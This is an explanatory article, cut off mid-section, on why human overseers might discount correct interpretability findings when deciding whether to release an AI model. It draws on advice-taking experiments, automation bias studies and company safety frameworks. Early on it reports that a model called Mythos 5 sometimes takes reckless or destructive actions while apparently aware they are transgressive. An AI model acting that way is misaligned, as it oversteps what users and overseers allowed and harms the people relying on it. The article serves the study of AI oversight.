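# Why human overseers may ignore correct interpretability evidence when deciding whether to deploy an AI model

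## The deployment decision and how advice-taking is measured

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain a model's behaviour by studying how the model represents its inputs and which internal mechanisms produce that behaviour. Part of its practical appeal is that if researchers could tell from a model's internals whether it was dangerous, the people deciding whether to release it could act on that evidence.

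Most of the doubt about this plan concerns the tools, which are still a long way from what it requires. But even if a tool's finding were correct, it would change the decision only if it reached someone with the authority to stop a release, and that person believed it and acted differently because of it.

Psychologists have studied a similar question since the 1990s. In their experiments, people give an opinion, hear someone else's, and can then revise their own. On average, they revise it less than they should. Most of these experiments involve everyday estimates, with some from medicine and lending, so applying them to an AI company requires working out what corresponds to what, starting with who advises whom.

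### Who advises and who decides

Interpretability evidence is a finding about a model's internal workings, such as which representations drive a behaviour, that someone offers as a reason for or against deploying the model. For example, in a June 2026 document on its models Mythos 5 and Fable 5, the AI company Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals, and that interpretability analyses indicate the model is aware at the time that the actions are transgressive. Behavioural tests alone could have caught the reckless actions, but the interpretability analyses add that the model is probably not just blundering. The person deciding on release must still work out how this finding should affect the decision.

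In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) distinguish findings, which they call "insights", from "actions", which are decisions that people make in response to an insight and would not have made otherwise. By this definition, if executives admire a finding but go ahead with the release they had already planned, the insight has not led to an action.

An overseer is a person or group member with the authority to approve, delay or stop the deployment of an AI model. Large companies have few overseers. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, internal experts assess the risks and draft a report. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then make the final decision on whether the assessment is adequate and on any deployment plans that depend on it. The board and a second oversight body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, receive the decision afterwards.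 They have to approve the report only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on marginal risk, the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the dangers other developers' models already pose.

OpenAI divides the work in a similar way. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group of leaders from across the company makes recommendations, which OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject, and a board committee provides oversight. The group can recommend approval, further evaluation or stronger protections, as OpenAI explained in *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. These rules may change, since Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that the company is rewriting the framework after its model Astra neared a critical threshold for cyber capabilities. At Google, a Launch Review forum inside Google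 DeepMind approves model releases, according to Google's *AI Responsibility Update 2026*.

So the people who run an interpretability tool will usually be advisers. They can be completely right and still not get their way.

The decision also isn't always a yes or no. Anthropic gave its Claude Mythos Preview model to a limited set of partners for defensive cybersecurity work instead of making it generally available. It did this because of a large jump in capabilities, not because of something researchers had found inside the model. For most of what follows, though, "deploy" and "don't deploy" are enough.

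Interpretability evidence already has a place in these procedures, at least on paper. Anthropic's policy includes plans for alignment assessments that draw meaningfully on mechanistic interpretability, which traces a model's internal computations. Under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), when a model reaches an early-warning capability level for misalignment risk, one route to deployment is a judgement that the model is very unlikely to have the propensities that would make it materially dangerous. A working interpretability tool would be an obvious source of evidence for that judgement.

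Konrad, Adam and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Open-Box Fallacy* that explaining how a system works and authorising its use are separate questions, and that evidence about internals is one of four kinds of evidence, along with behavioural tests, independent review, and input from domain experts and affected people. A model that engineers understand perfectly may still be unfit for release if nobody monitors it or can withdraw it afterwards. An overseer who accepts evidence that a model has no hidden bad motives, but holds the model back because there is no monitoring plan, is therefore not ignoring that evidence.

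### What "perfect" means

Perfect evidence is evidence that we assume is correct on the question asked, whether or not the overseer knows it is. The idea is for thought experiments, and no existing tool provides such evidence.

The stipulation that the tool is always right separates two causes of failure that are hard to tell apart in practice. If a company releases a model against the advice of its interpretability team and the release goes badly, the overseer may have been stubborn, or the team may have been wrong so often that nobody could have known to listen this time. With real tools, it could be either or both. If the tool's accuracy is fixed at 100%, any failure after the finding comes from how people use it.

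The evidence must also be correct on the question asked. Konrad and colleagues cite a clinical study with a 53-percentage-point gap between how well a model's internal representations detected hazards and how well its output responded to them. In such a case, the finding that the model represents the hazard could be flawless and still badly mislead an overseer who took it to mean that the model will warn the patient. From here on, the question is whether the model is dangerous to deploy, and perfect evidence is a correct yes (an alarm) or a correct no (an all-clear).

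Overruling a source is a plain mistake if the overseer knows it is never wrong, but to an overseer who doesn't know this, its findings look just like those of a flawed tool. People disagree about how much blame an overseer deserves for overruling the source in that case, but the first step is to measure how far the finding shifts the overseer's judgment.

### The judge–advisor system

The standard experiment on advice is the judge–advisor system, which researchers usually trace to a 1995 paper by Sniezek and Buckley. The "judge" is the person who decides. It runs like this:

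1. The judge answers a question alone, for instance by estimating the distance between two cities.
2. The judge sees an adviser's answer. The adviser may be another participant, an expert or an algorithm.
3. The judge gives a final answer, which may be the old one, the adviser's, or something else.

*A Systematic Review of Empirical Studies on Advice-Based Decisions* (Kämmer, Choshen-Hillel and colleagues, 2023) covers 143 studies from psychology and management. The typical laboratory experiment takes minutes, the adviser is an anonymous peer, and the judge can lose at most a small bonus for accuracy.

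The measurement depends on the answer in step 1. If a judge's final answer matches the advice, only the earlier answer can show whether the judge followed the adviser or already agreed. However, in several of the studies that Kämmer and colleagues reviewed, judges ended up closer to the adviser's estimate when they had not first made their own, apparently because writing down an opinion makes people hold on to it. Executives who have spent months planning a release presumably have an opinion already, so the version with a first estimate is probably the better model of them.

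Researchers now run the same experiment with AI as the adviser. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), participants read a profile of a person, made a yes-or-no prediction and rated their confidence on a seven-point scale. They then saw an AI's prediction with a plain-language explanation, had to identify the features the AI had highlighted to show they had read the explanation, and predicted again. This roughly resembles an executive reading a technical report before approving a model, although the explanation concerns a prediction about a person rather than the model's safety.

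When the answers are numbers, the usual measure is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a judge estimates the distance at 400 km, the adviser says 600 km, and the judge settles on 450 km. The judge has moved 50 km out of a possible 200, so the weight given to the advice is 0.25. The weight would be 0 if the judge had stayed at 400 and 1 if the judge had switched to 600.

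The ratio is negative when a judge moves away from the advice. For example, a judge who starts at 400, hears 600 and ends at 380 gets a weight of −0.1. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI advice in pathology, points out that the formula divides by zero if the advice equals the first estimate. When the two are close, a small change can produce a large weight, so a judge who says 400, hears 404 and ends at 410 gets a weight of 2.5. The ratio doesn't work for yes-or-no answers, so researchers often measure how frequently people change their answer to match the advice, which *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) calls the switch fraction.

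### How much weight is the right weight?

For two equally good judges, the usual benchmark is a weight of 0.5 on the advice, which means averaging the two estimates. Averaging helps because independent errors partly cancel. If the true distance is 480 km, estimates of 400 and 600 miss by 80 and 120, while their average of 500 misses by only 20. Averaging may not help as much in a single case, since both people may err in the same direction, but it reduces error over many cases. Suppose both people's estimates are unbiased, their errors are independent, and each has an expected squared error of σ². A final estimate that gives the advice a weight of w then has an expected squared error of ((1 − w)² + w²)σ². This is smallest at w = 0.5, where it is half the expected squared error of either person's own estimate.

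People tend to fall short of this. Kämmer and colleagues put the typical adjustment in estimation tasks at about a third of the distance from the initial estimate to the advice. Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000) called this habit egocentric discounting in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*. Yaniv's 2004 paper, *Receiving other people's advice*, also found that judges gave more weight to their own opinion than to the adviser's.

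But 0.5 is the benchmark for an equal, and a perfect tool is no equal. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) has a formula that covers both cases. Let r be the precision of the advice relative to the precision of the judge's own opinion, as the judge perceives it, where precision means how tightly estimates cluster around the truth (one divided by the variance of the errors). A judge who combines the two opinions accordingly gives the advice a weight of

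w = r / (1 + r)

If the advice is as precise as the overseer's own estimate (r = 1), its correct weight is 0.5. If it is nine times as precise, the weight is 0.9. The weight approaches 1 as r grows without limit, which is the case of a source that makes no errors. If the overseer knows that the evidence is perfect, the correct weight is therefore 1, and any lower weight adds the overseer's own errors to the final estimate.

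The formula also gives r from an observed weight. A weight of 0.39, roughly the average across the pooled experiments, implies an r of about 0.64. A judge who revises by this rule and gives advice that weight is treating the adviser as about two-thirds as precise as the judge. If the adviser is infallible, the judge is greatly underestimating the adviser's precision.

The benchmark of 0.5 also assumes that the two opinions are independent. Inside a company they often won't be, since the executive and the interpretability team may have read the same test results. It is then unclear how much weight the executive should give an imperfect adviser's opinion, though the right weight for a perfect source is still 1.

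### Appropriate reliance

The weight of advice measures how far somebody moved toward the advice, not whether they should have, and with real advisers moving is often a mistake. Researchers who study people working with AI therefore use the term "appropriate reliance" for accepting advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. They call rejecting right advice underreliance and accepting wrong advice overreliance.

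Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments that tried to measure this and found little agreement on how to do it. About half used a pair of measures that Schemmer and colleagues introduced in 2023. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) reproduces the definitions:

- Relative AI reliance takes the cases in which the person was wrong at first and the advice was right. It is the share of those cases in which the person ends up right.
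- Relative self-reliance takes the cases in which the person was right at first and the advice was wrong. It is the share of those cases in which the person stays right.

Suppose someone sorts 100 online reviews into genuine and fake, and gets 40 wrong before seeing an AI's advice. The AI is right about 30 of those 40, and the person switches to its answer on 12, so relative AI reliance is 12/30, or 0.4. Of the 60 reviews the person got right, the AI is wrong about 10, and the person keeps the correct answer on 7, so relative self-reliance is 7/10, or 0.7.

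If the AI were perfect, it would be right about all 40 of the person's mistakes, so relative AI reliance could still be calculated, over 40 cases instead of 30. But there would be no wrong advice to resist, so relative self-reliance would be zero divided by zero, which is undefined.

| First answer | Advice | Final answer | What happened | Possible with a perfect source? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | Correct reliance on the advice | Yes |
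| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Underreliance | Yes |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Correct self-reliance | No |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Overreliance | No |

With perfect evidence, the failure to look for is underreliance, which makes the problem simpler than it is in real life. But relative AI reliance leaves out the cases in which the advice is wrong, so an overseer who approved every finding unread would score a perfect 1, even with a tool that was wrong half the time. A high score with a perfect source is therefore no evidence that the overseer can tell good findings from bad ones. Raees and Papangelis raise a similar concern about people who do well with an accurate system by accepting everything it recommends.

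### When a discount changes the decision

How much underreliance does it take to do harm? That depends on what is at stake. Suppose that deploying a safe model gains B, deploying a dangerous one loses L, and not deploying gains and loses nothing. If the overseer puts the probability of danger at p, deployment is worth (1 − p)B − pL on average. This is positive as long as p is below

B / (B + L)

The deployment threshold is the probability of danger above which an overseer should not deploy. If the harm from a dangerous release (L) would be nine times the benefit of a safe one (B), the threshold is 10%. If the harm and benefit are equal, it is 50%.

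Real overseers may never write such a number down. Under Anthropic's policy, the company explains whether and why the benefits justify the risks. Google makes deployment depend on an "acceptable level" of risk and acknowledges that its assessments will often involve some subjective analysis. Still, anyone who decides by weighing risks against benefits has a threshold, whether or not they know what it is.

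Take an overseer who thinks there is a 5% chance that a model is dangerous. The interpretability team raises an alarm, and the alarm is correct, so the right probability is 100%. The overseer gives it a weight of 0.39:

0.05 + 0.39 × (1 − 0.05) ≈ 0.42

Another overseer starts at 30% and receives a correct all-clear, so the right probability is 0%. With the same weight:

0.30 + 0.39 × (0 − 0.30) ≈ 0.18

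| Starting belief | Correct finding | Belief afterwards | With a 10% threshold (L = 9B) | With a 50% threshold (L = B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Alarm | 42% | Stops the model, rightly | Deploys a dangerous model |
| 30% | All-clear | 18% | Holds back a safe model | Deploys the model, rightly |

After the alarm, the overseer's estimated probability that the model is dangerous was more than eight times as high, so the overseer does not seem to have ignored the evidence. But the estimate was still below the 50% threshold for withholding the model, so the overseer deployed the dangerous model, as they would have without the interpretability evidence.

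An alarm stops deployment if the overseer gives it a weight above (t − p)/(1 − p), where p is their initial estimate of the probability that the model is dangerous and t is the threshold. For the overseer at 5%, that weight is a little over 0.05 when the threshold is 10%, and about 0.47 when it is 50%. An all-clear leads to deployment if its weight is above 1 − t/p, which is about 0.67 for the overseer at 30% with a 10% threshold. A weight of 0.5 would only lower that overseer's estimate to 15%. Overseers with a low threshold can therefore discount alarms heavily and still stop dangerous models, but they will hold back safe ones unless they give an all-clear a lot of weight. Overseers with a high threshold can release safe models while giving an all-clear little weight, but they will deploy dangerous ones if they discount alarms too heavily.

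The calculation above applies a weight measured on estimates to probabilities, which is an extrapolation. The result depends on the scale used for averaging. If the same opinions are averaged in log-odds, another common way to express probabilities, an adviser who is certain pulls the judge all the way to certainty at any weight above zero. The 39% weight is also an average, which could describe very different groups. Everyone might move 39% of the way toward the advice, or 39 people in 100 might adopt it completely while the other 61 don't move at all. In the second case, 61 of 100 overseers who started at 5% would deploy the dangerous model even with the 10% threshold, whereas under the calculation above, all 100 would stop it.

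*Stuck on Suggestions* cites a study closer to the overseer's situation, in which general practitioners assessed patients' cancer risk with the help of an AI system and gave its advice an average weight of about 0.54. At that weight, the alarm would raise the overseer's estimate from 5% to 56%, enough to stop the model at either threshold. The all-clear would leave the other overseer's estimate at about 14%, and the safe model would still not be deployed. Kämmer and colleagues also found weaker signs of discounting when people choose between options than when they estimate quantities, and a deployment decision is a choice. So 0.39 may well be too pessimistic for overseers. But the doctors were not deciding whether to release a product that their employer had spent heavily to build, so the figure should not be read as a forecast in either direction.

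There are four views on how overseers would respond to a correct interpretability finding. The first is that they would discount it because people overrate their own opinions. The second is that people trust explanations too readily, so the greater danger is an overseer who believes any claim that comes with a convincing account of the model's internals. The third is that overseers would discount the finding and would be right to, since they can't tell a perfect tool from a flawed one. The fourth is that belief matters little, because whether anyone acts on the evidence depends on money, competition and fear of blame.

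## The view that overseers will discount evidence that is correct

On the first view, overseers will already have an opinion when they receive a correct finding, and will revise that opinion only partway toward the finding. They may do this even if they are acting in good faith and have nothing against interpretability. People treat most advice this way, including advice that is exactly right.

### The experiments on egocentric discounting

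In the first study in *Receiving other people's advice*, Yaniv asked 30 undergraduates to date 15 historical events, such as the opening of the Suez Canal. The students then saw each question again, along with their own answer and one that a computer had drawn at random from 50 earlier students' answers. They earned a small bonus for every final answer more accurate than average, so they had a financial reason to use the advice well.

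The advisers were at least as accurate as the judges, with an average error of about 50 years compared with the judges' 56. Yet the judges gave the advice an average weight of 0.27, and 28 of the 30 gave it less than 0.5 on average. Yaniv calculated that the weights that would have brought the final answers closest to the truth averaged 0.44.

The students never learned whether the advice was good, but Yaniv and Kleinberger had found similar results in an earlier experiment where people got feedback. After each question, people saw the correct answer, so they could keep track of the adviser's accuracy. They gave good advisers more weight than poor ones, but they discounted both.

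The students lost surprisingly little accuracy by discounting the advice. Taking it into account cut their average error from 56 years to 45, and Yaniv calculated that adding 0.17 to the weight of every piece of advice would have cut the remaining error by 3–6%, which was not statistically significant. Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel (2012) nevertheless called the harm from discounting advice considerable, especially when several opinions are available. People give two, four or eight outside opinions about the same total weight, so overseers who hear the same warning from four independent teams may change their view little more than if they had heard it from one.

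The loss was small in the 2004 study because the advisers were only about as accurate as the judges. When the two sources are independent and equally good, giving the advice a weight of 0.27 makes the typical error only about 10% larger than it would be at the best weight, 0.5. The loss from underweighting advice grows as the adviser becomes more accurate. If the adviser is perfect, a weight of 0.27 leaves 73% of the judge's original error, all of which a weight of 1 would remove.

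One set of experiments, designed for another purpose, came close to testing how people treat perfect evidence. Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Vigilant conservatism in evaluating communicated information*, asked online workers to estimate life expectancy in eight countries, and then showed them what they believed was another participant's answer. On most questions it was actually the CIA's figure, which the researchers treated as the truth. Across four experiments, people gave these correct answers average weights between 0.16 and 0.23. This suggests that advice gains little influence just from being correct, though participants had no particular reason to trust a stranger's guess, so discounting it was not necessarily foolish.

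Overseers may give evidence somewhat more weight when it is correct. In Yaniv's third study, half the advice pointed toward the truth and half pointed away from it. When the advice was a medium distance from their own answers, the better-informed judges gave the helpful advice a weight of 0.33 and the unhelpful advice 0.23, presumably because they could think of more facts that supported the helpful advice.

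*A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled 346 effect sizes from 129 independent datasets covering 17,296 participants. The average weight of advice was 0.39 (95% confidence interval 0.37 to 0.42). The deployment example uses this average.

The true average may be lower. One standard check suggested that eight studies with low weights were missing from the literature, and another found signs of publication bias. Researchers also usually record a move away from the advice as a weight of zero, which raises the average. The narrow confidence interval describes only the average, and weights differ a lot between situations, since sampling error accounted for less than 1% of the variation between results. Information people had heard about the adviser's quality explained some of this variation, but their age, gender and country's degree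 of individualism made no detectable difference.

Overseers might give an alarm less weight than they give average advice, because it would often be far from what they believe. In Yaniv's second study, the better-informed judges gave a weight of 0.33 to advice close to their own answer but only 0.17 to advice far from it. The less-informed judges showed no such decline. If an overseer who sees a 5% chance that the model is dangerous gives a correct alarm a weight of 0.17, their estimate rises to only 21%.

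### Why people discount advice

The main explanations for discounting have different implications for interpretability. Yaniv's explanation is that people know the reasons for their own opinion but not for the adviser's. This would also explain why the better-informed students gave advice less weight than the others did (0.20 against 0.33 in the first study), since they could remember more in support of their own answers.

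If Yaniv is right, overseers are likely to discount interpretability evidence less than most advice, because a team that can show which representations drive a dangerous behaviour gives its reasons along with its verdict. But this holds only if the overseer can follow those reasons. An executive who remembers months of good test results, and needs a specialist to explain the new finding, may still find the reasons for release easier to recall.

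Another explanation is anchoring, in which people's first estimate affects how they interpret whatever they hear next. If this is right, a better explanation of the model's internals would help little, and the team would do better to report before the overseer has settled on a view. Trouche and colleagues doubt that anchoring fully explains the discounting, because anchors usually have only short-term effects, while people still discount advice when they do several other tasks between making their first estimate and hearing the advice.

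People may instead discount advice because they think they are better judges than the adviser. In that case, explaining the interpretability team's reasons would help only if it raised the overseer's opinion of the team, and a record of correct calls might help more.

Soll and Mannes (2011), in *Judgmental aggregation strategies depend on whether the self is involved*, tested two of these explanations, access to reasons and inflated self-regard, and concluded that neither was adequate. If people cling to an estimate because of the reasons behind it, they should cling less when they can no longer see the cues they based it on, but the judges in the study did not. The judges did overrate themselves relative to their advisers, but they discounted advice more than this could explain.

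In the same experiment, participants tended to average when they combined two other people's estimates, but when one of the two estimates was their own, they often ignored the other person's. They received the same feedback about accuracy in both cases. So people seem to understand averaging but don't apply it to their own estimates. An overseer might weigh conflicting reports from two teams sensibly and still give both too little weight against a view the overseer already holds.

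Trouche and colleagues tested the role of reasons by deceiving their participants. On one of the eight questions in their first experiment, they presented a made-up number as the participant's previous answer and the participant's real answer as advice. About three-quarters of the 99 participants didn't notice. These people gave the "advice" an average weight of 0.39, staying closer to the made-up number they believed was their own. If reasons were what mattered, they should have favoured the "advice", since that was the answer they had reasons for.

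That was still more than the 0.23 they gave to advice on the ordinary questions, so their reasons may have had some effect. Trouche and colleagues suspected that familiarity was responsible, because people tend to find a statement more believable when they have encountered it before. In two further experiments they made the two numbers equally familiar, and the weight fell to 0.26 and 0.29.

People can also invent reasons for whatever they take to be their opinion. To leave less time for this, Trouche and colleagues told participants in a fourth experiment to answer as quickly as possible, and found just as much discounting. This is weak evidence that invented reasons don't explain the discounting, because unhurried participants took 6.3 seconds on average and hurried ones still took 5.4, which is long enough to think of a reason why people in Brazil might live to 70.

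Trouche and colleagues propose that people evolved to be wary of what others tell them, since other people's interests rarely match their own. They call this "vigilant conservatism". It explains the purpose of discounting, so it could operate through several of the mental processes above, and it implies that discounting may be a sensible defence. They argue that trust in the source or a strong argument can overcome the wariness, and cite several experiments in which people discounted advice less when they could exchange arguments with the adviser.

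These tests make it less likely that judges discount advice only because they lack access to the adviser's reasons, which interpretability could supply. But neither experiment gave judges the adviser's reasons, as an interpretability team would. Soll and Mannes took away the judges' own reasons, and Trouche and colleagues attached the judges' reasons to the wrong answer.

### What an average weight hides

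The average of 0.39 may come from people who respond very differently. *Decline, Adopt, or Compromise* (Himmelstein and Budescu, 2022) notes that weights typically cluster at exactly 0, at exactly 1, and somewhere in between. Yaniv's first study had a similar spread, with 58% of the weights at roughly 0.3 or below, 22% at roughly 0.7 or above, and 20% around the middle.

Himmelstein and Budescu therefore use a "dual-hurdle" model, which splits the response into two stages. People first decide whether to decline the advice, adopt it or compromise. Those who compromise then choose how far to move. If a is the share of people who adopt the advice, c the share who compromise, and m the average weight among those who compromise, then

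average weight = a + c × m

People who decline have a weight of zero, which lowers the average. For example, if 35 people in 100 decline, 10 adopt and 55 compromise with an average weight of 0.53, the overall average is 0.10 + 0.55 × 0.53 ≈ 0.39. Yet the 55 who compromise are not discounting on average, because their average weight is above the usual benchmark of 0.5.

*When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ*, a meta-analysis presented by Helmer, Ventura and colleagues in 2026, applied this kind of model to more than 100,000 observations from 49 studies. Overall, people most often compromised and fairly rarely adopted advice outright. But responses varied widely across studies and individuals, and in some studies people declined advice more often than they compromised.

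This changes the deployment example. Of 100 overseers who each start at 5% and receive a correct alarm, 35 would stay at 5%, 55 would move to about 55%, and 10 would move to 100%. This assumes that they respond like the group above and that everyone who compromises uses a weight of 0.53. The table shows how many of the 100 would deploy the dangerous model.

| How the 100 overseers respond | Deploy with a 10% threshold | Deploy with a 50% threshold |
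|---|---|---|
| All give the alarm a weight of 0.39 | 0 | 100 |
| 35 decline, 55 compromise, 10 adopt | 35 | 35 |
| 61 decline, 39 adopt | 61 | 61 |

The average weight is the same in every row. A low threshold does not protect against overseers who ignore the alarm, because they make the same decision they would have made without it. But when the threshold is high, the mixed groups do better than the uniform one, because at least some of their members take the alarm seriously enough to stop.

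The people who compromise would also vary in how much weight they give the alarm. With a 50% threshold, anyone who gave it a weight below about 0.47 would still deploy, so the 35 in the last column of the second row is probably too low.

If some overseers ignore evidence completely, the number who must agree to stop a release also matters. Suppose two overseers each have an independent 35% chance of ignoring a correct alarm. If either can stop the release, the model is released only when both ignore the alarm, which happens about 12% of the time. If both must agree to stop it, the model is released about 58% of the time. Two executives who heard the same briefing probably wouldn't respond independently, so a second overseer would add less protection than in this example.

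People who refuse to change their estimates account for only some of the discounting of advice. Himmelstein and Budescu reanalysed an experiment in which people estimated distances between European capitals. Outright refusals explained why people discounted advice that was very close to their own estimate. But the general preference for their own opinion came mainly from people who compromised but stayed too close to their original estimate.

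### Radiologists and an AI that beat most of them

Students guessing dates are very different from executives deciding on a release. Radiologists are somewhat closer, since they are professionals who make judgments that affect patients' health. For *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) recruited 227 radiologists to read chest X-rays of past patients from Stanford's hospital system. For each patient, the radiologists gave the probability of various conditions and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. The experiment varied whether they saw the X-ray alone or with the patient's clinical history, an AI's predictions, or both.

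The AI was CheXpert, an image classifier trained on about 224,000 chest X-rays. It gave a probability for each condition, with no explanation. Agarwal and colleagues measured accuracy against the averaged opinion of five experienced chest specialists, because these conditions often have no definitive test. By this standard, the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists.

The radiologists also had good reason to take the AI seriously. Before starting, they read about how well it had performed compared with other radiologists and looked at 50 example cases with its predictions. In a survey at the end, only 16% thought it was inaccurate.

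When radiologists saw the AI's predictions, the average gap between their probabilities and the AI's shrank by 18%. But their average accuracy did not improve, whereas seeing the clinical history reduced their error by 4%. The predictions made radiologists more accurate when the AI was confident that a condition was absent, or when the radiologist was unsure. They made radiologists less accurate when the AI was uncertain, or when the radiologist was already confident that nothing was wrong, and these losses roughly cancelled out the gains.

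To find out why, Agarwal and colleagues compared what radiologists did with what they should have done. They used cases in which the same radiologist had assessed the same patient both with and without the AI, in most cases at least two weeks apart. The assessment without the AI showed what the radiologist believed beforehand. A statistical model, trained on the specialists' verdicts, then estimated how much the AI's prediction should have changed that belief. In the equation they fitted, which is simplest to write in odds (the probability that the condition is present divided by the probability that it is absent),

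final odds = (likelihood ratio of the AI's prediction)^b × (radiologist's own odds)^d

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the AI's prediction is if the patient has the condition than if not. Someone who combines the information correctly gives a weight of 1 to both the AI's information (b) and their own (d). Automation neglect means that b is smaller than d. Agarwal and colleagues estimated b at 0.26 and d at 0.88.

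For example, suppose a radiologist puts the probability of a condition at 20%, and the AI makes a prediction that is nine times as likely if the patient has it. If the two sources are independent, the probability should rise to 69%. With the estimated values of b and d, it rises to only 34%.

The radiologists' other mistake was to treat the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading, when both came largely from the same X-ray. This can explain why the AI sometimes made things worse, which automation neglect can't, since a person who merely underreacts still moves in the right direction. Suppose 10% of patients have a condition, and the AI puts one patient's probability at 30%. On its own, that prediction is a reason to raise the estimate above 10%. But if the radiologist has seen the same shadow on the X-ray and already put the probability at 50%, the AI's lower figure may be a reason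 to lower the estimate. A radiologist who ignores the overlap raises it instead. Agarwal and colleagues estimated that ignoring the overlap pointed radiologists in the wrong direction in 22.5% of cases, and in those cases the AI increased their errors.

They compared this account with two others in which radiologists allowed for the overlap, and the first fitted the data much better. The estimate of b ranged from 0.25 to 0.53 across the three accounts, but it was well below d in all of them.

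With perfect evidence, the overlap would stop mattering, but automation neglect could remain. Suppose an overseer puts the probability of danger at 5%, then receives a strong but inconclusive finding, one that is 100 times as likely if the model is dangerous as if it is safe. The probability should rise to 84%, but with the radiologists' values of b and d, it would rise only to 20%. This overseer would pass a 50% threshold only if the finding were about 21,000 times as likely if the model is dangerous, when 19 times should be enough.

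The figure of 21,000 shouldn't be taken literally, because Agarwal and colleagues capped probabilities at 5% and 95% when they fitted the equation, and evidence that strong is far outside their data. People may well respond differently to evidence that is close to proof. As with averaging in log-odds, conclusive evidence would convince anyone whose b is above zero, but only if they knew it was conclusive.

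The experiment also differs from a deployment decision in ways that could make overseers neglect evidence more or less than the radiologists did. The radiologists read dozens of cases, whereas an overseer makes few release decisions and gets little practice with the tool. The radiologists also had no stake in finding a patient healthy. Offering some of them a bonus for accuracy made no significant difference. The AI gave them only probabilities, so the experiment doesn't show whether giving reasons would have reduced the neglect.

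Agarwal and colleagues leave open whether the radiologists reasoned badly or reasoned correctly from a mistaken idea of how good the AI was. Results also varied a lot between radiologists, and 48% became more accurate with the AI's help.

### Do professionals discount more?

Overseers are usually experienced, and some evidence suggests that experience makes discounting worse. In the fourth experiment of *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019), Logg, Minson and Moore compared lay people with professionals who regularly make forecasts. The professionals gave an algorithm's advice less weight, which made their forecasts less accurate. In a product-launch task, Ribeiro and colleagues found that professionals gave the algorithm's advice an average weight of 0.23, compared with 0.36 for online workers. Launching a product is somewhat like releasing a model, but the two samples came from different countries,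 so the gap may have had little to do with professional experience.

Not all professionals give advice such low weights. In one of the studies that Bailey and colleagues pooled, 199 professionals in Chile and the Netherlands estimated the costs of vacations and furniture. They gave advice an average weight of 0.40, almost exactly the average across all the pooled studies. They may have felt no more expert on those questions than anyone else. That would fit Yaniv's finding that people discount advice more when they know more about the question, although Trouche and colleagues found no relation between how accurate people were and how much they discounted advice.

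People who know more than their advisers should give advice less weight. But the better-informed students in Yaniv's study gave it a weight of just 0.20, even though they were only slightly more accurate than the advisers, with an average error of 46 years against 50. If a source is always correct, everyone should give it a weight of 1, however much they know.

An executive at an AI company may know the product, its customers and its test results well but know little about the model's internal workings. The executive may defer to an interpretability finding like a novice if they take it as a claim about internal representations, which they may accept the team understands better. But if they take it as a claim about whether their product is safe, they are likely to have their own view and may discount the finding like an expert.

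## The view that overseers trust explanations too much

An executive who defers to the interpretability team like a novice will act on the team's mistakes as well as its correct findings. Much of the research on automated advice treats this excessive trust as the main danger. People tend to follow a machine's recommendation, especially when it comes with a persuasive explanation. If overseers behave this way, they probably won't ignore a correct warning. They are more likely to release a dangerous model because an explanation convinced them it was safe.

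### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output even when it is wrong or other evidence contradicts it. Mosier and colleagues named it and divided it into two kinds of error, as Roy, Rashid and Mia explain in *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026). In an omission error, people miss something because the machine didn't flag it. An overseer would make this error by not investigating a danger that the interpretability tool missed. In a commission error, people give up a correct judgment because the machine contradicted it. An overseer would make this error by dropping a justified worry after a false all-clear.

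In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse* describes early studies in which faulty advice led experienced pilots to make dangerous decisions in flight simulators, and radiologists missed cancers after a flawed system gave them bad recommendations.

In a more recent experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which Roy and colleagues describe, 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI. Each suggestion was a rating on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. The researchers deliberately made the suggestion wrong for 12 of the 40 mammograms.

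| Readers | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but the very experienced readers still misrated more than half of the mammograms that came with wrong suggestions. The study compared ratings made with right and wrong suggestions, so it doesn't show how well the same readers would have rated those 12 mammograms without a suggestion.

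Computer aids may even hurt the performance of good readers the most. Povyakalo and colleagues studied software that marks possible cancers on mammograms. The software raised the share of cancers found by 1.6 percentage points among the readers who were worst at telling cancers from healthy tissue, and lowered it by 14.5 points among the six best.

European law also treats overreliance as the error to guard against. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring and lending, so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to stay aware that they may tend to rely too much on the system's output, which the article calls automation bias, and must be able to disregard or override that output. The article doesn't mention the opposite tendency to reject correct output, but it does require that overseers be able to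 interpret the output correctly, which could help with either error.

Article 14 does not apply yet. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 or August 2, 2028, depending on the type of system (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). Once it applies, it will cover people who supervise a high-risk system in use, not executives at an AI company deciding how much to trust an interpretability finding before a release.

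### How an explanation inflates belief

In *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm* (2025), Khanna, Wang and colleagues tested whether explanations make overreliance worse. They asked 257 medical students to choose the right medicine from five options in 15 cases each. The students divided 100 percentage points among the options, saw advice from the language model GPT-4o, and then divided the points again. They earned more for putting more points on the correct answer, and their accuracy also raised money for patients.

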